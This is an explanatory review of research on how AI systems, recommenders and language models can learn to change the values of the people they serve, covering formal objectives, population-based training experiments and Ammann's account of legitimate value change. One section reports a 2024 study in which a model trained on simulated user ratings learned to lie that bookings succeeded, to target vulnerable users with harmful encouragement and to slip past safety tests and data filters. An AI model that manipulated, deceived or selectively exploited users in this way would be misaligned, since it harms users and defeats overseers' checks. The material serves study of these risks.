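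$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_\Delta)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

for some positive number ε. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is best by real-time reward influences the person. In words, if the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could be, an AI that looks far enough ahead will make the change.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, influences the person, and then acts to satisfy the changed person well. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so the policy loses a fixed amount of reward. Because the model is finite and deterministic, the policy eventually repeats a cycle, and the opening steps don't affect its long-run average reward. That average is therefore more than ε higher than the average of any policy that doesn't influence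 the person. Over a long enough horizon, this advantage adds up to more than any fixed loss.

In Nadia's case, the long-run averages are 0.9 liked tracks per play for pop and 0.4 for jazz. Converting her to pop initially loses 6 liked tracks, since she likes 2 of the first twenty instead of 8. The service then gains half a liked track per play, so it makes up the loss after twelve more. Conversion therefore produces more liked tracks overall once the horizon exceeds 32 tracks. If Nadia hated pop so much that converting her lost the equivalent of 600 liked tracks, conversion would still increase the total over a horizon of more than 1,220, so even a very strong initial objection does little to protect her from being converted.

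The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob's case doesn't meet the condition that the change be permanent, because he returns to his natural state whenever the AI does nothing, yet real-time reward still favours influencing him. The theorem also concerns only the best possible policy. It does not show that a real training method will find that policy, or that the changed person will be worse off by any standard other than the one they started with.

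### How the horizon changes the incentive

Researchers have disagreed about whether developers should keep horizons short. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing several effects of the horizon.

A short horizon limits what an AI can learn to do. If influencing someone takes twenty steps, an AI that plans only ten steps ahead cannot carry out the whole plan in training and discover that it works. Even when the AI can influence someone, a short horizon may leave too little time for this to increase its total reward. A music service that looks 25 tracks ahead could change Nadia's taste, but the gains within those 25 tracks would not make up for the losses along the way. But a short horizon can also make influence look better than it is, because it leaves out any later drop in the person's satisfaction.

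Carroll and colleagues give an example in which all of these effects can occur. An AI must either leave a person alone throughout or influence them throughout. Leaving them alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, after which the AI earns 9 points from the changed person, then 8, then 7, and so on into negative numbers.

| Horizon in steps | Total for leaving the person alone | Total for influencing them |
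|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the AI cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but it earns less reward if it does. Influence is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, but not from sixteen onwards. A developer who found this AI influencing people at a horizon of ten could stop it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the best policy at every odd horizon but at no even one, although they regard such cases as contrived.

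The example also shows that the theorem does not cover every kind of influence. The changed person's scores keep falling, so their long-run average is lower than the original person's, and the theorem's condition fails.

### Clickbait and the myopic objective

The shortest useful horizon is a single step. A myopic objective considers only the reward for the present step, scored by the values the person has now:

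$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

An AI with this objective gains nothing from making the person easier to please later, because it doesn't count future reward. It may still influence people, because the behaviour that brings the most immediate reward can also change them.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less satisfied from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives 5 points to a day of news and 8 to a day of clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 2 to either. A myopic recommender, which maximizes only the immediate score, shows the trusting user clickbait. After that it gets 2 points a day instead of the 5 it would have gotten by showing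 only news. If showing news counts as inaction, then even a recommender with the shortest possible horizon has an incentive to influence the user.

If the horizon is extended to three days, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 points, less than the 15 from showing only news. However, the best plan is to show news on the first two days and clickbait on the third, which earns 18, because the objective doesn't count anything after the third day. A recommender that runs for a fixed period therefore has an incentive to mislead the user at the end. If it instead runs indefinitely and makes a new three-day plan every morning, it never reaches the last day of a plan, so it keeps showing news.

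According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the approach worked. But they warn that a longer horizon can also let a recommender learn slower strategies that a myopic system could not, such as addicting users. They leave open whether recommenders in use learn such strategies.

A myopic AI can also stop someone from changing back. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him conspiracy theories earns the most reward now, so the AI shows him more. He would have returned to his natural state if the AI had done nothing, so the AI keeps him as he is without planning to.

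### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

A developer who accepts these drawbacks still has to make sure that the AI really is myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, it would learn that behaviour more often than chance. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. They asked whether changing the training method, without changing the objective, could reveal a hidden incentive.

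One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that cares only about the present round should therefore always defect and earn −0.5 a round, although it would earn 0 by always cooperating. Cooperation here stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now for a more rewarding situation later, as influencing a person often does. Krueger and colleagues wanted the program to defect, since this would show that the long-term incentive had stayed hidden.

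The programs almost always defected when trained with an ordinary learning algorithm and a horizon of one round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each program still learned only from its present reward, but programs that had been cooperating were in a better situation and scored higher, so the method copied them. Programs in large populations often ended up cooperating. In a separate test, a program predicted two numbers and could make one easier to predict by giving a worse answer for the other. Population-based training had a similar effect there.

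Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates from experience how rewarding each move is, sometimes failed even without a population. Because it usually repeats its last move, its experience is mostly of defection following defection and cooperation following cooperation. This can lead it to estimate that cooperation is as rewarding as defection, or more so. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

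Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. Greater accuracy did not fully explain these effects. When recommenders were compared at the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy and less below it.

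The researchers built the changes in users' interests into this toy model, so it provides no evidence about how much real recommenders change people. It does show that a method for selecting among short-sighted systems can favour the ones that change their users most. Something similar could happen at a company that trains its recommender only on the next click but keeps whichever version has the best results after a month.

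Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another program would receive the benefits of its investment. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time with small populations and very frequent copying. The remedy did not work well in the news recommender.

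### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence users to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They started the conversations from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

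In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking conversations, an error that the user could not see prevented the model from booking a trip. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. It also left out the risks when users asked for advice about trying something harmful, and strongly agreed with users who asked political questions, however extreme their views. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

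At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they varied the share of vulnerable users. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this without being told to look for vulnerable people, because treating the two groups differently earns the highest total rating. In most of the experiments the descriptions suggested that these users were gullible, but the targeting also occurred when they did not.

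This behaviour was hard to detect and to remove. The version trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking conversations, however, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

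Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified encouraging harm by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and rarely expressed a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. But a developer who looked only for openly malicious reasoning would probably have missed most of the problem.

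The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour. They point to another study from the same period that found similar effects with real people in less serious tasks. Their results are strong evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit the people who give them, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model to change what those people value. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the booking users were deceived about a fact. The advice conversations come closest to a change in values, because undecided users became more likely to act and then gave better ratings if they enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their setup was unrealistic.

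The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so the harmful behaviour emerged at nearly myopic horizons. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly in exploratory experiments with horizons of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that Williams and colleagues blamed the training method. The experiment therefore leaves untested whether longer horizons make language models more likely to influence their users, as the theorem suggests they could.

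## Objectives meant to remove the incentive to influence

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence and creates others. Researchers have therefore tried to change what the AI maximises, so that it gains nothing by changing the person it serves. Most of these proposals depend on a comparison with how the person's values would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

### Scoring by the values a person would have had

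An AI that follows a user's initial values ignores everything the user later learns. Under *natural-shifts reward*, the values that score the AI's actions can change over time, but only as they would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues write this objective as

$$U_{\text{natural}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

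For each step t, the developer calculates the probability that the person would be in each cognitive state θ under the inaction policy, then averages how the person would score the AI's actual behavior in each state, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a therapy client would have come to question his unhealthy habits of thought by spring anyway. The developer then scores the spring sessions as he would if he were questioning those habits, so the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging them.

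This objective also removes the music service's incentive to convert Nadia to pop. If the service had left her alone, she would have remained a jazz fan and liked only one pop track in ten. Playing her 100 pop tracks therefore earns 10 points, however much she enjoys them after converting, while playing her 100 jazz tracks earns 40.

But the AI can still change people if their unchanged selves would approve of the actions that change them. Without his assistant, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so ambitious Derek scores every step, and the assistant pushes him into a life he dislikes, as it does under initial reward. The clickbait recommender fails similarly. A user who saw only ordinary news would have kept trusting the recommendations, and a trusting user gives a day of clickbait 8 points and a day of news 5. Over three days, clickbait gets 24 points and news gets 15, although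 the real user is disillusioned after the first day and then gives a day of clickbait only 2.

Natural-shifts reward can even lead an AI to guarantee a change that was only possible. In a variation on Bob's case, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that his friends would have made him a conspiracy theorist by next month. In that month, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, and doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The AI therefore shows him the theories, which converts him even if his friends would have failed.

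*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) tested a version of this idea on simulated users. The researchers trained a model to predict how users' preferences change. The model could not observe the preferences, so it inferred them from each user's history, on the assumption that people choose in a noisily rational way. The researchers could then estimate how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences before deployment. They treated the way preferences would have changed without interference as one example of a safe shift, and penalised recommenders for moving users outside the safe range. In the simulation, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still attracted engagement. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check their model against the rules by which the simulated users changed, and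 nobody knows those rules for real users.

### Allowing no change at all

Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding influence outright. *Constrained real-time reward* lets each self score its own moment, but the AI may choose only among policies that leave the development of the person's values as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U_{\text{real-time}}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

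The AI can no longer raise its score by making the person easier to please. It leaves Bob and Derek alone, and the recommender shows news instead of clickbait.

However, in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, this objective favours only doing nothing. The personal trainer may never nudge Diana, because a nudge would change her. As written, the constraint makes no exception for small or welcome effects. An assistant that suggests recipes to Alice violates it if the recipes make her one per cent more likely to start liking lentils. A developer could allow small changes, but would then have to decide where to set the limit.

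The constraint also requires the AI to let bad changes happen. If Bob's friends were going to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the AI would not be allowed to show him the evidence that would have prevented it.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed values

A less drastic approach is to let the AI affect people's values but not reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to harm it deliberately. They count a user's preferences as delicate, since few developers would want to specify which preferences their users should have.

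In the causal graph of a recommender, arrows run from the posts to the user's clicks both directly and through the user's preferences. Over several steps, the posts can also affect preferences indirectly by changing other things that influence them later. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow that carries the effect of the AI's action into the preferences. They keep the arrow from preferences to clicks, so the recommender still has to account for what the user likes.

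To assess an action a, the developer chooses a default action ā and works out how the preferences Z would develop after it. The developer then calculates the total reward as if the AI had taken action a but the preferences had developed as they would after ā:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here π is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards. In the earlier example, the user clicks on six political posts, two of them only because the posts have made him angrier. If showing cookery is the default, the political posts earn 4 points instead of 6. If he would click on five cookery posts, the recommender now shows him cookery.

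Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, which makes the short path worthless, so it takes the long one.

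But if the agent accidentally pushes the person into the river, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less reassuring when the delicate thing is a person's values. A music service that accidentally changed Nadia's taste would then serve the new taste and measure its next effect on her relative to it, so many accidental changes could add up.

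Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

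The method is safe only if the delicate thing is also what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also warn that the posts someone finds most interesting might be the ones that radicalise them. In that case, a recommender that chose interesting posts would radicalise its users even though it gained nothing from the change.

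*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects control incentives with intention. Under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility. A recommender trained on a path-specific objective would therefore not intend to radicalise anyone. This matters if deliberate manipulation is the main danger, but the recommender could still radicalise users unintentionally.

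The calculation is also difficult. It requires knowing how someone would respond to political posts if they held the opinions that cookery posts would have given them, and no such person exists to observe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot measure these effects without further assumptions. Developers can calculate them in a simulation, but only if they have drawn the right causal graph and decided which parts of a person are delicate.

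### Learning what a person values without steering the answer

An AI that is still learning someone's values can also cheat by steering what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this *motivated value selection*. For example, the AI might ask leading questions or wait to ask until the person is tired.

In Armstrong's deliberately absurd example, an AI thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which to value. Suppose it judges every outcome by its current values, which are split evenly between the two. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, depending on the answer, for an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask.

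The AI can correct this mistake by judging its later actions using the values it will have learned by then. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. But if the AI can predict that the programmer will answer "cake", asking is worth only 1, while remaining ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the AI avoids the question. Similarly, an assistant might avoid asking Alice about her diet if it expected her to choose a diet that was harder to arrange.

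To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a condition that he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. Let C(u) mean that the utility function u is the correct one. For every u and every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u)\mid a)\right]=P(C(u))$$

An answer may move the AI's estimate from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the AI cannot choose an action that it expects to move the estimate in a particular direction. Armstrong shows that this condition is not enough. Suppose the AI does not yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to be told that the harder one is right. Its estimates stay at 0.5 on average, but it still has an incentive to avoid the answer, because hearing it would lower its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the AI might learn. Armstrong did not know how to build an AI that met this stronger condition, and thought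 it might be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong also proposed an AI that is indifferent to changes in its own values. Whenever its utility function changes from u to v, it receives a correction equal to what it expected to gain under u minus what it expects to gain under v. If those figures are 40 and 72, the correction is −32, and the AI gains nothing from the change. Armstrong accepts that such an AI would sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. For example, an assistant designed this way might expect Alice to start caring about her savings next year, but it would still spend them all on a slightly better dinner tonight.

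Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two conditions on how an AI learns a reward function. A learning process ρ is *unriggable* if nothing the AI does can change, on average, the reward function it will learn. For every history so far, h_m, the following quantity must be the same under every policy π:

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

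Here h_n is a complete history of actions and observations, ξ is the AI's prior belief about its environment, and e_ρ(h_n) is the average reward function it would learn from that history. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the AI can discover but not alter:

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

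In this formula, μ is a possible environment and η is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in that environment. The AI's experience changes only its beliefs about which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who asks one parent which career to want and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will earn 10 points after hearing "banker" and 1 after hearing "doctor". The learning process's properties depend on what the child expects the parents to say.

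| What the child expects | Average reward from asking the mother | Average reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

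When the parents agree, the child can learn the answer but not influence it. When their answers are independent, the child cannot predict which parent will say "banker", so asking one is no better on average than asking the other. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career. In the riggable case, the child would accept 5 fewer points of reward, whichever career results, to ask the mother instead of the father.

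Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process is equivalent on average to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. Without that assumption, an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In one example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent receives a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule to reward losing instead. The reward functions for a white win and a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

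Constrained real-time reward has a similar gap when a user's development depends partly on chance. It fixes the probability of each course of development, but not the circumstances in which it occurs. If Bob had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist, the AI could prevent his conversion when his friends would have succeeded and convert him when they would have failed. This would satisfy the constraint as long as the overall chance stayed at 40 per cent.

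Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the method relies on a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the AI had not acted. Alice's assistant would have to learn what she would have said if it had never spoken to her. The assistant would then gain nothing by steering her answers, but its advice could still change her values as a side effect.

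### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that permits influence when none of a person's possible selves would object to it. They call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

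Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to R_θ. Doing nothing always passes the test, so Carroll and colleagues also require the AI to choose a policy that is *Pareto efficient* among those that pass. This means that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. They call the combination ParetoUD.

ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to pursue either career, or it can do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Suppose the undecided Taylor gives 5 points to each career. A Taylor who has become a cook gives 10 to cooking and 3 to teaching, a Taylor who has become a teacher gives the reverse, and all three give 0 to remaining stuck. Both careers pass the test, and doing nothing is no longer efficient. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor to pursue either career, but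 does not determine which. Constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor stuck.

However, people's possible selves rarely agree so well, and each has a veto. Tired Diana vetoes the nudge and natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing for either of them. Even selves that the AI could create but never will have a veto. Suppose the AI could also show Bob football highlights, which natural Bob rates 10 points higher than inaction and influenced Bob rates 10 points lower. Influenced Bob's veto prevents the AI from showing them.

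Under ParetoUD, an AI may also influence someone in a way that leaves them feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who drinks too little water. One optimal policy under this objective is to make him anxious about dehydration. The original Charlie likes the result because he drinks more. Anxious Charlie doesn't object either, since he would presumably be even less satisfied if he drank less. But Charlie's score for his own situation falls from −1 before the change to −5 after it. This drop doesn't rule out the policy because each self compares only what the AI does for him, not being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess and suggest that future models let people score changes in their own values directly.

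### The choice between influence and inaction

The table shows what an AI would do under three of these objectives in the examples of Carroll and colleagues.

| Person | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, in his natural state | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Derek, the would-be poet | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
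| The news reader | Shows clickbait | Shows news | Shows news |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Charlie, who drinks too little | Makes him anxious | Leaves him alone | Makes him anxious |

In these five cases, showing news counts as inaction, so constrained real-time reward never recommends anything else. ParetoUD recommends something else only for Charlie. Natural-shifts reward permits more actions, some of them harmful.

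Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time, final, initial, privileged and myopic reward, and find that each either allows some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They conclude that developers must choose between adding value only where it is uncontroversial, which favours inaction, and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. If only inaction passes ParetoUD, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

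Carroll and colleagues rely on counterexamples. One case is enough to show that an objective can fail, but the failure of eight objectives does not show that a ninth would fail. An impossibility theorem would have to state what a good objective must achieve and prove that no objective can achieve all of it. They claim only that there may be no straightforward solution. Some of the cases also count as failures only under their moral judgements, which they invite readers to dispute. Someone who admires Derek's ambition, for example, may think that natural-shifts reward serves him well.

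The comparison between Bob and Diana comes closest to a general result, because any objective gives the same answer for two identical models. But this is a problem only if the two cases deserve different answers, and they might differ in a model that included how each person's values had changed.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic that AI systems can behave acceptably even if nobody can define what would be best. People already manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves.

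### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need an inaction policy, and the choice of policy can reverse which action they favour, even if the user and the objectives stay the same. Suppose a company's recommender has always shown clickbait, so its engineers use clickbait as the inaction policy instead of ordinary news. The user would become disillusioned under that policy, so constrained real-time reward requires the recommender to disillusion them. ParetoUD also favours clickbait, because the trusting self gives clickbait 8 points a day and vetoes a change to news.

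Path-specific objectives allow more choice of baseline. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to compare the AI with a default policy that the developer trusts. If nobody can simulate such a policy, the developer can assume that preferences follow some simple rule, or freeze them as they are now. In the simulated news recommender, all three approaches reduced drift by similar amounts, and the trusted policy did slightly better. That policy recommended articles at random, which also changed users' interests. A default policy can therefore be useful even if it influences users, but someone has to decide that its influence is acceptable.

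Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction policy as a tool for theoretical analysis. They point out that other AI safety work uses similar baselines and that researchers have tried to approximate inaction in practice, as in the 2022 recommender experiment.

This defence is convincing in theory. The clickbait recommender clearly has an incentive to influence users who would otherwise see news, and the baseline lets researchers describe that incentive precisely. The defence helps less when an AI has to act on one of these objectives, because somebody must choose the baseline before the AI can calculate its score. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution when inaction is hard to define. Here, that may mean trying several plausible baselines and avoiding actions that score well under only one.

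Even an accurately measured baseline may be a poor standard for these objectives to use. If Bob did not use this AI, he might use a competitor's recommender that showed him conspiracy theories all day. His values would then have developed without this AI's influence, but the recommender would have manipulated them.

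## Telling acceptable value change from unacceptable

A good teacher and a cult can move someone's values equally far from where they would otherwise have been, so measuring that distance cannot show whether the influence was acceptable. A definition of alignment that permits some influence needs a further test.

Two characters from Nora Ammann's essays on AI and changing values are useful for comparing such tests. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a jazz concert he attends with a friend who loves jazz. But he suspects that jazz has some value he cannot yet hear, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first but eventually loves it. Elsa also starts out indifferent to jazz, but she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. She comes to love it too. Daniel and Elsa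 end up with the same new value, so if only one of the changes was acceptable, the difference must lie in how they came to hold it.

### Whether the person directed the change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues from three premises that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) defends the first premise, that human values are malleable. The other two are that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. In the abstract of her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that the resulting risks are already visible.

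Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of an institution. She applies it to the process that changes a value and leaves aside whether the new value is good, because a change in values also changes the standard for judging the change. Daniel would have called an evening of jazz wasted before his values changed and well spent afterwards. Legitimacy can come in degrees, and she allows that some cases may be neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

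Her test is how far the person directed the process, and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel passes because he chose to listen and could have given up at any time. He acted on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are based on a value the person only partly grasps so far. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct the process.

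Ammann adds a third character, Finley, who has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and the recommender served its owner's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Ammann considers the case ambiguous. This matters because Finley's case is the most similar to what AI systems do now.

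### Medication, consent and other objections

In the comments on Ammann's essay, one reader tried three simple rules that might explain these judgements and found an exception to each. The first was that a change is illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain, as heroin does. Antidepressants do that too, and few people would object to their effect on someone with depression. The second was that the person must take the drug voluntarily, but a patient might willingly take an antidepressant without knowing that it will cause schizophrenia in their case. The third was that the person must foresee the change and approve of it. As an exception, the reader imagined people being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them one per cent more like a mass murderer. Anyone who takes one is more likely to take another, and approves of each step towards a result they would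 have found horrifying at the start.

Ammann's test deals with some of these cases. Antidepressants can pass if the patient can stop taking them, and they may increase the patient's ability to direct their own life. The patient who develops schizophrenia consented to the drug but could not foresee the change, so they did not direct it. The murder pill is harder because the person chooses every dose and could refuse the next one, but each dose makes them less likely to want to refuse. The test requires that someone can change course if they choose to, but it does not settle cases where the process alters what they would choose.

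Medical ethicists face a similar problem. According to *Identity change and informed consent*, the standard answer is to tell patients that a treatment may change their identity, as with any other side effect. The paper argues that this overlooks much of what makes such decisions complicated. A patient who feels sick after an operation can usually judge the sickness by the same standards as before, but may not be able to judge a change in their own values that way.

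Ammann accepts that self-determination does not settle every question about legitimacy. She calls her account a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. These are hard cases for it because a six-year-old directs very little of their own upbringing.

The same reader thought people worry too much about changing values. In the reader's view, anyone who joins a new social group adopts its values outwardly at first and later comes to hold them sincerely, and this is fine. Daniel might have come to love jazz just because his friend's circle did. He would have directed the change less deliberately than in Ammann's version, but he could still have walked away.

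Another reader argued that an illegitimate change might still be acceptable. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be unable to stop halfway without getting hurt, and some worthwhile changes might likewise be impossible to interrupt. The reader suggested accepting such a change if the person would approve of it both now and after ideal reflection. Ammann saw the appeal of this, but she doubted that each person has a single idealised self, and pointed out that nobody knows what such a self would accept. She also acknowledged that her own test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked through a legitimate process. She accepted this because she thought abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

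Another objection is that manipulation may already have shaped the values people hold. Leaders have stirred up jingoism for their own ends, and employers may have taught people to value professional success more than the money and the work itself justify. Ammann agreed, and said that people can't completely escape their ideological surroundings and can only look for processes that sometimes push against them. This limits her test, because someone whose curiosity was shaped by earlier manipulation can pursue it freely and still end up where the manipulator wanted.

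Some philosophers deny that it matters how a person's values changed. *The problem of value change* (2025) considers whether carers should still follow instructions that a person with dementia wrote while healthy. The philosopher Karin Jongsma has argued that carers should not follow values that changed because of the disease, since the person lost the old values and did not choose the new ones. The paper criticises her claim that the way values changed is relevant to which values we should respect. If that criticism is right, carers would need another reason to prefer the earlier wishes, and Ammann would need another reason to treat Daniel and Elsa differently. However, Ammann is partly asking whether to prevent a change, while the carers have to decide which wishes to follow once it has happened. Someone could therefore think that the cult wronged Elsa and still respect her wish to hear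 jazz.

### Blocking a change the person would have made

Ammann also argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, because it would deny them a say in how they live. Another of her arguments draws on John Stuart Mill's case for liberty, which holds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and so should protect their ability to change their minds.

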